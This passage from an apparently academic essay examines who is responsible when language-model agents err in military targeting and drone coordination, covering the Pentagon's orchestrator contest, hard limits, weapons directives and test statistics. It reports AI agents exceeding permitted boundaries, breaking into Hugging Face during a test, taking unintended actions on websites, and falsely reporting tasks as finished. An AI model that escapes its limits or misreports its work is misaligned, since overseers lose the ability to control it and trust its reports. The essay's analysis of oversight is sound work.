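Davidovic first considers the objection that people exercise judgment while developing and testing the agent, and that this should be enough because governments already accept judgment before deployment as a form of control. She replies that human judgment can be so far removed from an outcome that it no longer serves its purposes, which include safety and assigning responsibility. She admits that how far is too far is one of the most important questions in the debate.

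A building code can explain why a tower survived an earthquake decades later, because the code set in advance how strong the columns had to be. So distance alone can't be the problem. The earlier decisions matter to the extent that they determined the outcome, which for an agent depends on how much its developers left open. Davidovic herself recommends that engineers fix some of the rules that coordinate the agent's work, rather than leave them to the language model to interpret. The more rules they fix this way, the better the objection works.

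Another objection is that people could monitor the agent while it runs. Davidovic accepts that true human oversight would satisfy at least some of those who demand human judgment, but thinks it impossible without another AI system to do the checking. She adds that people would then be judging whether the checking system was working, rather than whether the evidence about a truck was good, and that this takes different training. She leaves open whether that is enough.

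Her argument against live oversight seems right if oversight means following every step across thousands of data streams, but it is less convincing for a single identification. If the agent's case for the third truck depends on three images, a person can look at them and may see that the blue is a water container. Checking what the agent ignored is much harder, because finding a neglected report about another truck could mean searching everything the agent received.

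The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision about a strike. Davidovic answers with the prosecutor example and says that requiring final human approval in such cases is little more than "window-dressing". This is too strong if the commander has time to request data from another sensor or to call off the attack because the evidence is poor. A commander who does so changes the outcome, and an explanation of that outcome should include the commander's judgment. Her reply applies better to a commander who receives hundreds of identifications a day and has no independent way to question any of them.

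### Robillard's earlier decisions

Robillard would look for responsibility in the decisions people made before the agent started work. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) describes an autonomous weapon, if it is not a genuine agent, as an institution in physical form. On this view, it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by an office full of workers.

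Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, argues that what looks like a machine's choice is a complex action by the people who built it, and attributes it to the programmers' "collective intentionality". If the machine isn't a real decision-maker, those who design, oversee and use it bear the responsibility, "with no moral remainder left over". He accepts that dividing responsibility among them will be difficult, and suggests that legal ideas about causation and liability without fault could help.

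This describes conventional fusion well. If the software shows only the sensor output with the highest confidence, someone chose that rule, and the choice explains why a camera's lower-confidence warning never reached the operator. The agent's inference about the blue patch is harder to trace to an earlier human decision. The developers may never have thought about hostages, and perhaps nobody at Anduril or anywhere else decided how much a patch of blue should count. The model acquired its tendencies in training and applied them to a question the commander thought of that morning.

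Robillard can answer this, because he doesn't claim that every result matches some individual's intention. A group's output can differ from what its members want because each of them sees only part of the whole. Suppose a headquarters will attack a truck only if it carries weapons, no civilians are nearby and the attack can't wait. Three analysts vote on each condition separately, and the majority decides. The first doubts that there are weapons, the second thinks there are civilians nearby and the third thinks the attack can wait. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the headquarters attacks a truck that all three analysts believe it should leave alone.

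Nobody's intention explains why that attack went ahead, but people are clearly responsible for it. Someone chose a bad voting rule, and the analysts followed it although they could have objected. This example supports Robillard against the claim that responsibility disappears whenever a result matches no individual's intention.

But the rule's author could have discovered the flaw beforehand, because three analysts voting on three conditions can vote in only 512 ways, and a careful person could check them all. Nobody can check every inference an agent might make about every question a commander might ask. Robillard excuses harm that nobody could have foreseen, and calling the agent a human institution doesn't establish what its makers should have foreseen. He therefore needs at least some version of the boundedness premise to decide which of the agent's mistakes are accidents.

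Robillard's dilemma also conflates the claim that a system isn't a moral agent with the claim that people already made its choices. A sniffer dog isn't a moral agent, but when it barks at the wrong truck, its handler didn't choose that truck beforehand. We can still blame a handler who relied on a badly trained dog, because the handler had a duty to check its training. The people who field a language-model agent can be responsible in the same way, even if Robillard is wrong about whose choices the agent carries out.

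### From "nobody intended it" to "nobody is responsible"

In *Asymmetric Communication*, the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio accepts much of what Davidovic says about control but still holds people responsible. He says that agents carry out work delegated by humans, but may pursue a goal in ways their designers neither intended nor foresaw, and too fast for anyone to supervise. His example is an incident in July 2026 in which models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal combined unforeseen exploits and went beyond their permitted boundary before the people monitoring them intervened.

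Fenoglio treats this as a containment failure for which people must answer, because they set the goal, configured the permissions and drew the boundary. People can lose control in such cases, but accountability "does not migrate" to the machine.

Fenoglio argues that only people take part in the practice of making commitments and answering for them. That is a good reason not to blame the agent, but Sparrow also denies that the machine can be responsible, and he uses this as one step in his argument for a gap. Ruling out the machine doesn't show that any particular person did wrong. Fenoglio does show that some people remain answerable, because they made decisions about goals and permissions and can explain them.

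Davidovic says that the displacement of human judgment and the agent's opacity make it "significantly more difficult if not impossible" to assign responsibility for bad outcomes. She doesn't say outright that nobody is responsible, and she calls for new ways of assigning responsibility where people supervise agents that supervise other agents, which would be pointless if assigning it were always impossible. But someone defending a responsibility gap might go further and argue that if no human intent explains an outcome, no human is responsible for it.

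The voting example shows that this step is invalid as it stands. The step looks more plausible than it is because an explanation always answers a particular question, and one can ask at least two about the hostage's death. The first is why the force hit the truck with the hostage in it rather than the third truck. The answer is how the agent interpreted a patch of blue, which involves no human intent. The second is why the force attacked any truck based on an identification that nobody had checked. The answer is that the commander decided to, and perhaps that whoever fielded the agent decided to do so without requiring a check. Davidovic's argument concerns the first question, but if people can be responsible for taking a risk, the answer to the second is enough to make them answerable.

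Davidovic thinks human control can meaningfully reduce the safety risks of a simpler system, software that recognises objects for a drone that explodes on its target. If that software mistakes a bus for a tank, the intent of a developer or commander explains the mistake no better than it explains an agent's. But the software answers a fixed question, so its deployer can measure how often it is wrong and decide whether that is acceptable. The lack of a human intent behind a mistake therefore can't be what makes responsibility hard to assign for the agent. A more likely reason is that the agent's deployer doesn't know how often it will be wrong.

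That knowledge matters for blame. A commander who had time to look at the three images but didn't is blameworthy, and so is a deployer who gave commanders no way to see them. Suppose instead that the images looked convincing, the agent had done well in every available trial, and the commander had no time for another check because the trucks were about to cross a border. Then perhaps nobody is to blame for the hostage's death, even though the agent's inference caused it and people would have blamed a human analyst who carelessly made the same inference. Davidovic's argument is right about this case, but it needs further facts about what people could reasonably have known and done.

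A reader commenting on Robillard's 2017 blog post about the autonomous weapons debate accepts that there may be no gap in principle, but objects that with so many people involved, it may be impossible in practice to identify whom to blame. An agent's memory makes this harder. Investigators who look at the trucks a month later may be unable to tell whether the agent reasoned badly from good data or well from a false report in its memory. In the second case, the fault might lie with whoever entered the report.

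Deployers can save the agent's memory at the time of each identification, along with the reports it discarded. Davidovic also recommends "counterfactual" processing, which could mean running the identification again with one piece of evidence changed. If investigators removed the blue patch and the agent still named the third truck, they would know to look for another cause. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. They couldn't run the test if nobody had saved the data, and the deployer would be at fault for not saving it, even if nobody was at fault for the identification.

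## Agents that coordinate drones from plain-language orders

An agent that drafts plans or combines reports affects the world through the people who read its output, but one that coordinates drones also sends commands directly to machines. Some of those machines may be armed, so the agent's mistakes can do harm before anyone reads its output. But those mistakes may be easier to limit, because a drone accepts only certain commands and engineers can block any of them. If the boundedness premise holds for any open-ended agent, it should hold for this kind.

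### The orchestrator prize

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offered up to $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software. The software must turn a commander's speech, text or touch input into instructions for a whole fleet of vehicles, regardless of who made them (DIU, 2026). Companies compete in a series of sprints, dropping out if they fail one, and those that succeed can move straight to contracts for use in the field.

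The Pentagon wants agents that coordinate drones from plain-language orders because it has too few people to fly drones one at a time, as Ukrainian units do. The Navy has tested groups of robots for more than a decade, but Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes those trials as modest. In one, about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and in another the manoeuvres were choreographed.

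*SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (Manson) reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing together and will probably work on every part of the project. OpenAI is a partner in two of the selected bids, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. In one of them, its technology would only translate commanders' instructions into digital commands and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. Anthropic proposed using Claude to translate orders and coordinate the fleet, but not to choose targets. A person would have been able to stop the system. The Pentagon didn't select Anthropic's bid. Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*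 (2026).

Manson writes that some defence officials also want to use generative AI only for translation, not to control the drones' behaviour. But the contest's later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

The Pentagon has shown little of what the software can do. The day after the announcement, it released a short video of what seems to be a related experiment, in which one drone led three others that struck three simulated tanks within seconds. A human operator had designated the targets, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The contest was supposed to take six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department announced in November that the programme had advanced,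 but said it would publish the results only when the challenge ended. So outsiders can't yet tell how often an orchestrator misinterprets an order.

### From a sentence to commands

One of the sample orders in the contest's guidance tells a group of craft to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Suppose an officer gives this order to an orchestrator that controls two armed robot boats and an unarmed drone, all guarding a harbour. The software might handle it like this:

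1. It converts the officer's speech into text and matches "Line Bravo" to a line on the chart.
2. The language model splits the order into sub-tasks: keep the vehicles in place, use little power, watch the line, and judge whether anything that crosses it is a threat.
3. The model divides the sub-tasks among the vehicles. The first boat watches the line with its camera. The second switches off its engine and relays messages to the shore. The drone sits on the second boat's deck and takes off for five minutes every half hour.
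4. The software sends each vehicle commands in a fixed format. The first boat receives a position to hold, a direction for its camera and a condition for raising the alarm, and its autopilot works out the throttle and rudder movements.

The officer said nothing about a relay, or about keeping the drone on deck for most of the night. The officer also didn't specify whether the boats should report, follow, block or attack a threat that crosses the line. A human crew would check their standing orders or ask.

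Strachan, in *Team Players*, warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions. An orchestrator could ask the officer about a gap, but it may not recognise that there is one. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, had twenty researchers try to break a group of language-model agents over two weeks, and judged that the agents couldn't reliably tell when to hand a task back to a person. The officer may also be out of reach, since the contest's guidance requires the orchestrator to keep working when communications are intermittent.

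Confining a language model to translation therefore probably does not keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. Translating "hold position" leaves the model little to decide, but to translate "unless a threat crosses", it has to decide what counts as a threat and perhaps what to do about one. Engineers could define "threat" beforehand, but then officers would have to learn the definition, and the order would no longer be quite the plain language that the contest requires.

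### Bounding behaviours without listing them

A defender of the boundedness premise can accept all this and still argue that the fleet's behaviour is bounded because the model can act only through the commands that the vehicles accept, however it interprets the order.

Suppose there are 12 such commands, including "go to", "hold position", "point camera" and "release weapon", and a plan has 20 steps. There are then 12²⁰ possible plans, or about 3.8 × 10²¹. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about 120 million years to check them all. The real number of plans is much larger, because this count treats "go to" as the same command wherever the vehicle goes.

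Yet engineers can show that none of these plans releases a weapon outside a certain area. They put a separate program between the agent and the weapon. This program reads the vehicle's position and blocks the "release weapon" command if the vehicle is outside the area. The engineers then check each of the 12 commands once. Eleven don't release a weapon, and the other does so only inside the area. Since no single command can break the rule, no sequence of commands can, so the 12 checks cover every plan, including plans that nobody has imagined. The engineers don't have to understand the language model to make these checks.

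We can therefore bound a set of behaviours without listing them all. For example, we know that no even number ends in 7, although we cannot list every even number.

This considerably strengthens the no-gap argument. Himmelreich's commander learned nothing from "anything may happen", but a commander who knows that the boats can't release a weapon outside the area can rule out weapon releases across most of the map. The commander doesn't need to estimate the odds of those outcomes either, because they are zero as long as the separate program works.

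Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that machine autonomy is always bounded, and that this makes human control possible. The examples include the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend warships, which engineers developed in the 1970s without AI. Once a person switches on such a gun, it fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set. Similarly, some drones search an area for a class of target, such as enemy radars, using parameters that people programmed. But the warship guns also destroy friendly targets that fit the profile, so the wrong people may die even when a gun stays within its limits.

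An orchestrator fits Schraagen's description only if people set its parameters. If the officer says "stay well clear of the ferry route" and the language model converts this into coordinates, the model has set the boundary, and the separate program will strictly enforce it even if it is wrong. A hard limit requires a person to enter the coordinates, or at least check them on a chart.

### What each limit rules out

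Armed forces can limit an autonomous weapon in several ways, and the Pentagon's directive on such weapons already requires some of them. Each of the usual hard limits rules out something definite, as long as the program enforcing it has correct information.

| Hard limit | What it rules out | What the program has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Releasing a weapon while the vehicle is outside a boundary | The vehicle's position |
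| Time | Releasing a weapon before or after a set period | The time |
| Target class | Attacking anything that the software doesn't classify as, for example, an attack boat | The classification |
| Number of engagements | Attacking more than a set number of times | A count that includes every vehicle |
| Permission to fire | Attacking without a person's approval | Who gave the approval, and for which attack |

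Limits on area and time are the most dependable, because a navigation receiver and a clock can check them. But an enemy can transmit false navigation signals, and a missile released inside the area may land outside it unless engineers have allowed for its range. A time limit also helps because someone has to renew it. The agent that guarded a mountain road for a year would have needed a new decision every time its permission expired.

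A limit on target class gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the classifier mistakes one fishing boat in 200 for an attack boat. All 12²⁰ plans would still limit attacks to what the classifier labels an attack boat, but that doesn't guarantee what people care about, which is that only attack boats are attacked. The deployer again has to know the odds of attacking a fishing boat, which depend on how many fishing boats there are.

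Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage from wrongful attacks but doesn't prevent them. If the boats may attack only twice, they can make at most two wrongful attacks before someone has to intervene.

Withholding permission to fire seems to offer the most protection, but that protection depends on what the person approving the attack knows. Strachan imagines a watch officer who sends three underwater vehicles to inspect an intruder. The officer recognises the intruder's silhouette, the software reports a 98% match with a Chinese underwater drone, and the officer then gives a separate order to strike, with an authorisation code. This procedure rules out a strike that nobody ordered. But an officer, like the prosecutor in Davidovic's example, may still approve something they would have refused with better information.

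### Harm within the limits

Suppose all five limits are in force at the harbour and work as intended. The drone has been watching some fishing boats near Line Bravo. Then the first robot boat's camera picks up a wake, and the agent sends the drone to look at it. Nobody sees the fishing boats drift towards the same spot. The wake belongs to an attack boat. The officer approves an attack on it, and the explosion kills two fishermen. The agent caused this by moving a sensor away from civilians, and none of the limits prevented that move because they applied only to the weapon.

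Omissions are even harder to block. Suppose the second boat receives a radio message that a ferry has lost its steering and is drifting towards the harbour. The officer told the vehicles to save their batteries, so the agent holds the message for its next scheduled report, an hour later. A program that checks commands can't act on a command the agent never sends. Engineers can sometimes get around this by making one action a condition of another, such as blocking "release weapon" until the agent has broadcast a warning. But the ferry's message has nothing to do with releasing a weapon, so it would need its own rule.

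The agent might also report that the line was clear all night when the drone had spent most of the night on deck and seen nothing. Shapira and colleagues document several cases in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In one, an agent that was supposed to protect a secret disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were trying to cause failures, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the study doesn't show how often an orchestrator's reports would be wrong. It is still a reason for deployers to check those reports against the vehicles' own records.

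The contest's guidance addresses part of this problem. It requires the orchestrator to show operators realistically whether communications are working and what the vehicles are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". An officer who can see that the drone last observed the line 25 minutes ago is less likely to trust a report that the line is clear.

Permitted steps can also be harmful in combination. "Hold position" is usually safe, and so is "lights off", which saves power. Together they can leave an unlit boat in a shipping channel at night. A rule against this is easy to write once someone has thought of it. Twelve commands make only 66 pairs, so a team could consider them all. But they would also have to consider where and when the vehicles might carry out each pair, because an unlit boat is dangerous only where other vessels pass.

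So engineers who bound an agent's behaviour no longer have to list everything it might do, but they still have to list the results they want to prevent, and they can forget some of those too. One broad rule, such as "no civilian comes to harm", would cover the fishermen, the ferry and the unlit boat, but no program could enforce it, because the program would have to know where every civilian was and how each command would affect them. Rules that cover more of the possible harm tend to be harder to enforce, because programs can reliably enforce only rules about things they can measure when a command arrives, such as a position or a time.

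In answering the fishermen's families, a deployer can therefore point to the five limits as good evidence of care about the weapon, but not about the camera. To show care about the camera, the deployer would have needed to ask what harm could come from using it incompetently. Asking this would probably have revealed that someone might need to keep watching the fishing boats.

### Several agents at once

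Two agents can together cause harm that neither would have caused alone, even if each stays within its limits. Suppose a second headquarters has an agent that keeps boats away from a minefield north of the harbour. The agent broadcasts a warning, and thirty small boats turn south. The harbour agent then detects them crossing Line Bravo at once, classifies them as a mass attack and requests the officer's permission to fire. The officer has seconds to decide and may never have heard of the other agent.

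Each headquarters could have tested its own agent thoroughly without discovering this danger. The kind of regular inspection that Baum and colleagues recommend might not reveal it either, because each officer would see only one agent's record, and everything in it would look sensible. Whoever allowed both agents to operate in the same waters is best placed to prevent the harm. That person is fairly clearly to blame if they knew about both agents and never asked how the two might affect each other. If nobody had authority over both headquarters, the fault may lie in how the armed force divided its commands.

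Some hard limits still work when there are more agents. If no agent can release a weapon outside the area, then no group of agents can. A limit on the number of attacks is different, because five agents that may each attack three times can make 15 attacks. Engineers could make the agents share a single limit of three, but the agents would need to communicate to keep count, and an enemy can jam their communications. While the link was down, the agents would have to either stop attacking or risk exceeding the limit. Dividing the three attacks among the five agents beforehand would solve that problem, but at least two agents would be unable to attack at all.

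Unsafe practices can also spread between agents that exchange messages, as they did in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. A deployer who tests an orchestrator on its own wouldn't find out whether this can happen in a fleet.

### Whether the limits hold

The 12 checks prove only that the agent can't break the rule with those 12 commands. If it can also run code, or send messages to another system that controls the weapon, it may be able to act in ways the engineers didn't check. The engineers also have to be right that the separate program works and that the agent can't change it.

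Companies that build agents have been wrong about such limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

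These incidents weaken the claim that deployers know the bounds of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic built the models themselves and probably know more about containing them than most armed forces do. A commander who gets an orchestrator from a contractor has less reason to be confident about what it will do.

However, the agents in those incidents used general-purpose computers, which allow an enormous variety of actions. An orchestrator that can only send 12 commands over a radio link has far fewer ways around a limit. It can't get around some physical limits at all. For example, it can't fire missiles from a boat that carries none. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about a simple orchestrator, but stronger evidence about one that can write its own software or use other military networks. The later phases of the contest add the sharing of target information, which may require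 more connections to such networks, and engineers would have to check each one.

The incidents also make it foreseeable to later deployers that an agent may get past its limits, whatever the law requires for foreseeability. Not knowing how it will do so doesn't excuse them, just as someone who lends a car to a learner driver isn't excused by being unable to predict how the learner might crash.

The warning that "the agent may get past its limits" is specific enough to act on, unlike "something bad may happen". A deployer can have someone try to break the limits before relying on them, add another limit that still works if the first one fails, and keep the weapons physically locked until an officer needs them. Anyone who fielded an armed orchestrator without considering such precautions would be hard to excuse.

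Published incidents therefore weaken an argument against a responsibility gap if it relies on the deployer knowing what the agent can't do. But they support an argument like Himmelreich's, which relies on the deployer knowingly taking a risk.

But deployers can learn only from failures they hear about. If an armed force classified a similar incident, deployers elsewhere might have a fair excuse for not expecting the next one, and the people who kept the first one secret would share the blame. If the Pentagon's promised results from the orchestrator contest include the orders that the software misinterpreted and the limits that failed, officers who later use an orchestrator will have much less excuse for not expecting the same mistakes.

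## Testing rules written for weapons with a defined task

Before an armed force uses a new weapon, testers try to find out how often it fails, and lawyers check whether its use would be legal. The rules for these tests and reviews are the closest practical equivalent to Simpson and Müller's required level of reliability. Most of these rules work only if someone can describe the weapon's task beforehand, so it is unclear what they require for an open-ended agent.

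### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts, to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

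The testing rules are meant to make *unintended engagements* rare. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive requires an "acceptable" level of them that still allows the force to carry out its mission, but sets no maximum rate. It also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for reliability. Simpson and Müller are stricter and want the risk to civilians to be as low as technologically feasible.

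Several of the directive's requirements assume the boundedness premise. Any AI in a weapon must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers must check that it is safe and effective within them. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category, such as supervised guns that defend a ship. They must approve it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. After the first operational tests, testers must examine each new "operating state" of the weapon. A change to the state transition matrix, which shows how the weapon can move between states, may require retesting the whole system.

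A warship's gun can be in one of four states: off, searching, tracking or firing. Its matrix therefore has 16 entries, and engineers can check them all, for example to make sure that the gun can't go straight from searching to firing. An agent's state would include everything in its memory and every message it has received, so nobody could write out its matrix. Engineers could still write one for a program that enforces a hard limit, because the program may have only two states, weapon locked and weapon unlocked.

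The directive requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and monitoring after fielding for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, so it doesn't rely on testers foreseeing everything. It also requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing. This replaces the premise that the weapon could only ever do a few things with a duty to confine it to what testers have examined. A commander who ignores that duty is easy to blame if the weapon then kills the wrong people. But a commander who gives an agent only tested orders may still get a plan that nobody has tested.

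In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reported that the update was still pending in July. The department doesn't seem to have published one since.

### Legal reviews and the UN draft

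Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* explains that the protocol counts an attack as indiscriminate if soldiers cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires, so reviewers need to know whether they can do both. A reviewer might accept a tank-hunting missile for use in a desert but not in a city, where it could mistake buses for tanks. For an open-ended agent, the circumstances of use include orders given after the review, so the reviewer must choose between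 narrow and very wide approval, like the authorities in Simpson and Müller's scheme.

States have also spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The wording was provisional because the states had agreed that no part of the text would be final until all of it was.

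An earlier draft included limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of use, according to *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Article 36. A previous draft also required states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The updated draft dropped that clause, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for its return. The clause concerned a weapon's effects, so an armed agent with unpredictable plans might have satisfied it if hard limits kept those effects predictable.

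The updated draft kept duties to preserve "context-appropriate human judgment and control". But when the experts finished their work in September 2026, a United Nations transcript recorded Turkey's statement that it reads such language as adding nothing to existing law.

The convention's review conference in November could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty. But it works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

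### Agents that fire nothing

Whether these rules apply to an agent depends on how close it is to a weapon.

| Rule | Agent that drafts plans for a commander | Agent that identifies targets for a weapon's operator | Agent that can fire without a person choosing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Probably, if it is part of a weapon system | Yes |
| Article 36 review | Disputed | Disputed, unless it is part of a new weapon | Yes |
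| UN draft of December 2025 | No | No, if a person decides on the attack | Yes |

The directive covers only weapon systems. These include semi-autonomous weapons, even those with software that identifies or prioritises targets for an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons are subject to the testing rules but don't need the special senior approvals. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select individual targets or a particular group, such as one flotilla. Selecting a general class isn't enough. So if the officer guarding the harbour lets the robot boats fire at any "threat" that crosses the line, the boats are autonomous weapons.

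The idea of an unintended engagement is also hard to apply when an agent gives advice. If an agent wrongly reports that a truck carrying civilians is full of soldiers, and the commander orders an attack on it, the commander intends to hit the truck but not to kill civilians. One could still call the engagement unintended, but the weapon hit the truck the commander chose, so a test of the weapon would find nothing wrong.

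Article 36 reviews cover "means and methods of warfare" as well as weapons, so they might apply to an agent that proposes targets. The Cove describes an open academic debate over whether such software needs another review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. If it does, a force that changes models every few months would regularly need reviewers.

CSIS wants the new version of the directive to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Its proposed definition requires that the software can select and engage targets, which leaves out a planning agent. But CSIS also says the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include one that schedules fuel deliveries. The Pentagon would have to choose between these readings. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security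 Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, Trump's June memorandum also requires security and reliability tests of AI systems, so it may fill part of the gap without a new definition.

### What 300 flawless trials show

Suppose testers give an agent 300 independent tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and for higher failure rates it is even lower. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%.

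This figure depends on the trials being independent. If the testers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent's success depended only on the scenario, the 300 runs would count as only 30 independent trials. The ceiling on the failure rate would then be about 9.5%.

The figure also holds only for tasks like those in the test. If a fifth of the agent's real tasks are of a kind nobody tested, the trials set no limit on its failure rate for those tasks, and it could fail all of them. The guaranteed upper limit on its overall failure rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%.

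The agent may do much better than that, and people who know the model may have good reason to expect it to handle the new tasks as well as the old ones. But that relies on their judgment of how similar the tasks are, which the 300 trials didn't test. More trials of the same kind would hardly lower the overall ceiling. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the ceiling for the tested tasks falls to about 0.1%, but the overall ceiling is still about 20.1%.

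The 1% ceiling would hold overall if the testers could draw their 300 tasks at random from all the tasks the agent will ever get, but they can't draw from orders that nobody has given yet.

### Reliable for whom, and where

Wood argues that a weapon's reliability always depends on more than the weapon itself. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a swamp and even more often in a sandy desert. In the desert, a marine who keeps clearing out the sand will get better results than a beginner. We should therefore ask whether a particular user can rely on a weapon for a particular task. Wood directs this argument against critics who reject autonomous weapons in general as unreliable, but it applies equally to anyone who calls an agent reliable without specifying the task.

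Another of Wood's examples is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, it has done what anyone who knew its design would expect, and Wood blames the people who used it in the wrong place. This reasoning works because the missile follows a rule simple enough for its users to predict where it will go wrong, and nobody has such a rule for a language-model agent.

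Wood points out that a system can be opaque and still reliable, as combat dogs and human soldiers are. But reliability at one task doesn't guarantee reliability at another, and a dog that guards a gate well may be useless at searching a building.

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that armed forces have adopted language models for targeting much faster than anyone has learned to test them for that use. AI companies mostly set their own safety tests, which are run in controlled, static conditions and don't cover the law of war or advice to commanders. Shoker and Dorsey want testers to examine the model together with its data, its operators and the speed at which they work, because a model that does well on its own may do badly when an officer has seconds to check its output.

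They also discuss the Pentagon's report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. They point out that saving time doesn't show that the information was more accurate. The civilian protection centre that developed the assistant shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

Shoker and Dorsey conclude that states should have to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law. An armed force could prove this for an agent with a defined task, but could hardly do so for one that takes any order. Their proposal would therefore restrict open-ended agents more than its wording suggests. That restriction seems right for targeting, where a mistake can kill people before anyone can correct it.

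The Cove article illustrates its complaint about the missing Australian standard with an officer who must decide whether to strike a target that an ally's model has proposed with a confidence of 0.94. The officer radios a legal officer to ask whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and improvises a procedure. The strike goes well, but the article attributes this to luck. If Wood is right, the officer also needed to know under what conditions, and with which users, a confidence of 0.94 had proved accurate.

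### Testing by family of tasks

An armed force could divide the agent's work into groups of similar tasks and test each group separately. The Cove proposes a grid for writing procedures that could serve as a starting point. The grid combines five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for the AI, which makes 45 boxes. At 300 flawless trials per box, a full test would take 13,500 trials. Computers can run simulations quickly, but officers and lawyers would have to judge many of the results. If the Pentagon keeps to its target of adopting new models within 30 days of release, they would have to judge up to 450 a day.

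The result for each family of tasks would still depend on how well the trials represent the tasks in it. For example, "Recommend a target at short notice" covers both a lone tank in a desert and a command post in an apartment block. Splitting that family in two doubles the testing, and the testers may not know which differences matter until the agent fails. Sorting tasks into families is still useful because it shows which parts of the agent's work nobody has tested.

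The deployer can then restrict the agent to tested families. If the restriction works perfectly, the ceiling in the earlier example returns to 1%. But a person or program has to sort the orders. Suppose that 20 of every 100 orders are of an untested kind, and the sorter catches 18 of them. The agent still receives two untested orders among its 82, so the ceiling is (80 × 1% + 2 × 100%) ÷ 82, or about 3.4%. That is far below 20.8%, though most of the remaining risk comes from the two orders the sorter missed.

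A third precaution is to monitor the agent and withdraw it when it fails. *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford policy memo by Solomon, proposes an oversight committee that would keep a log of every output for at least five years and a register of the tests run on each model. Before deployment, testers would try to trick the model into leaking data or misusing its tools. Independent auditors would later test it in simulated crises, and the force would suspend it immediately if it failed.

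Monitoring detects frequent failures sooner than rare ones. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks will probably complete its first 500 without failing. Monitors also have to recognise a failure, which is difficult if the agent has left out a report that nobody else has read. Withdrawing the agent after its first failure doesn't help the people already harmed. Monitoring is therefore much better suited to tasks where people can correct mistakes, such as supply planning, than to choosing targets.

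### Skipped tests and missing tests

A deployer who skips an available test exposes people to a risk without trying to find out how large it is, and is blameworthy for that even if nobody gets hurt. Whether the deployer is also to blame for a particular death is less clear. Suppose the agent makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 tasks. A test of 300 trials would have had only about a one-in-four chance of revealing this, so the deployer can argue that testing would probably have changed nothing. Simpson and Müller's argument about learner drivers implies that this does not excuse the deployer.

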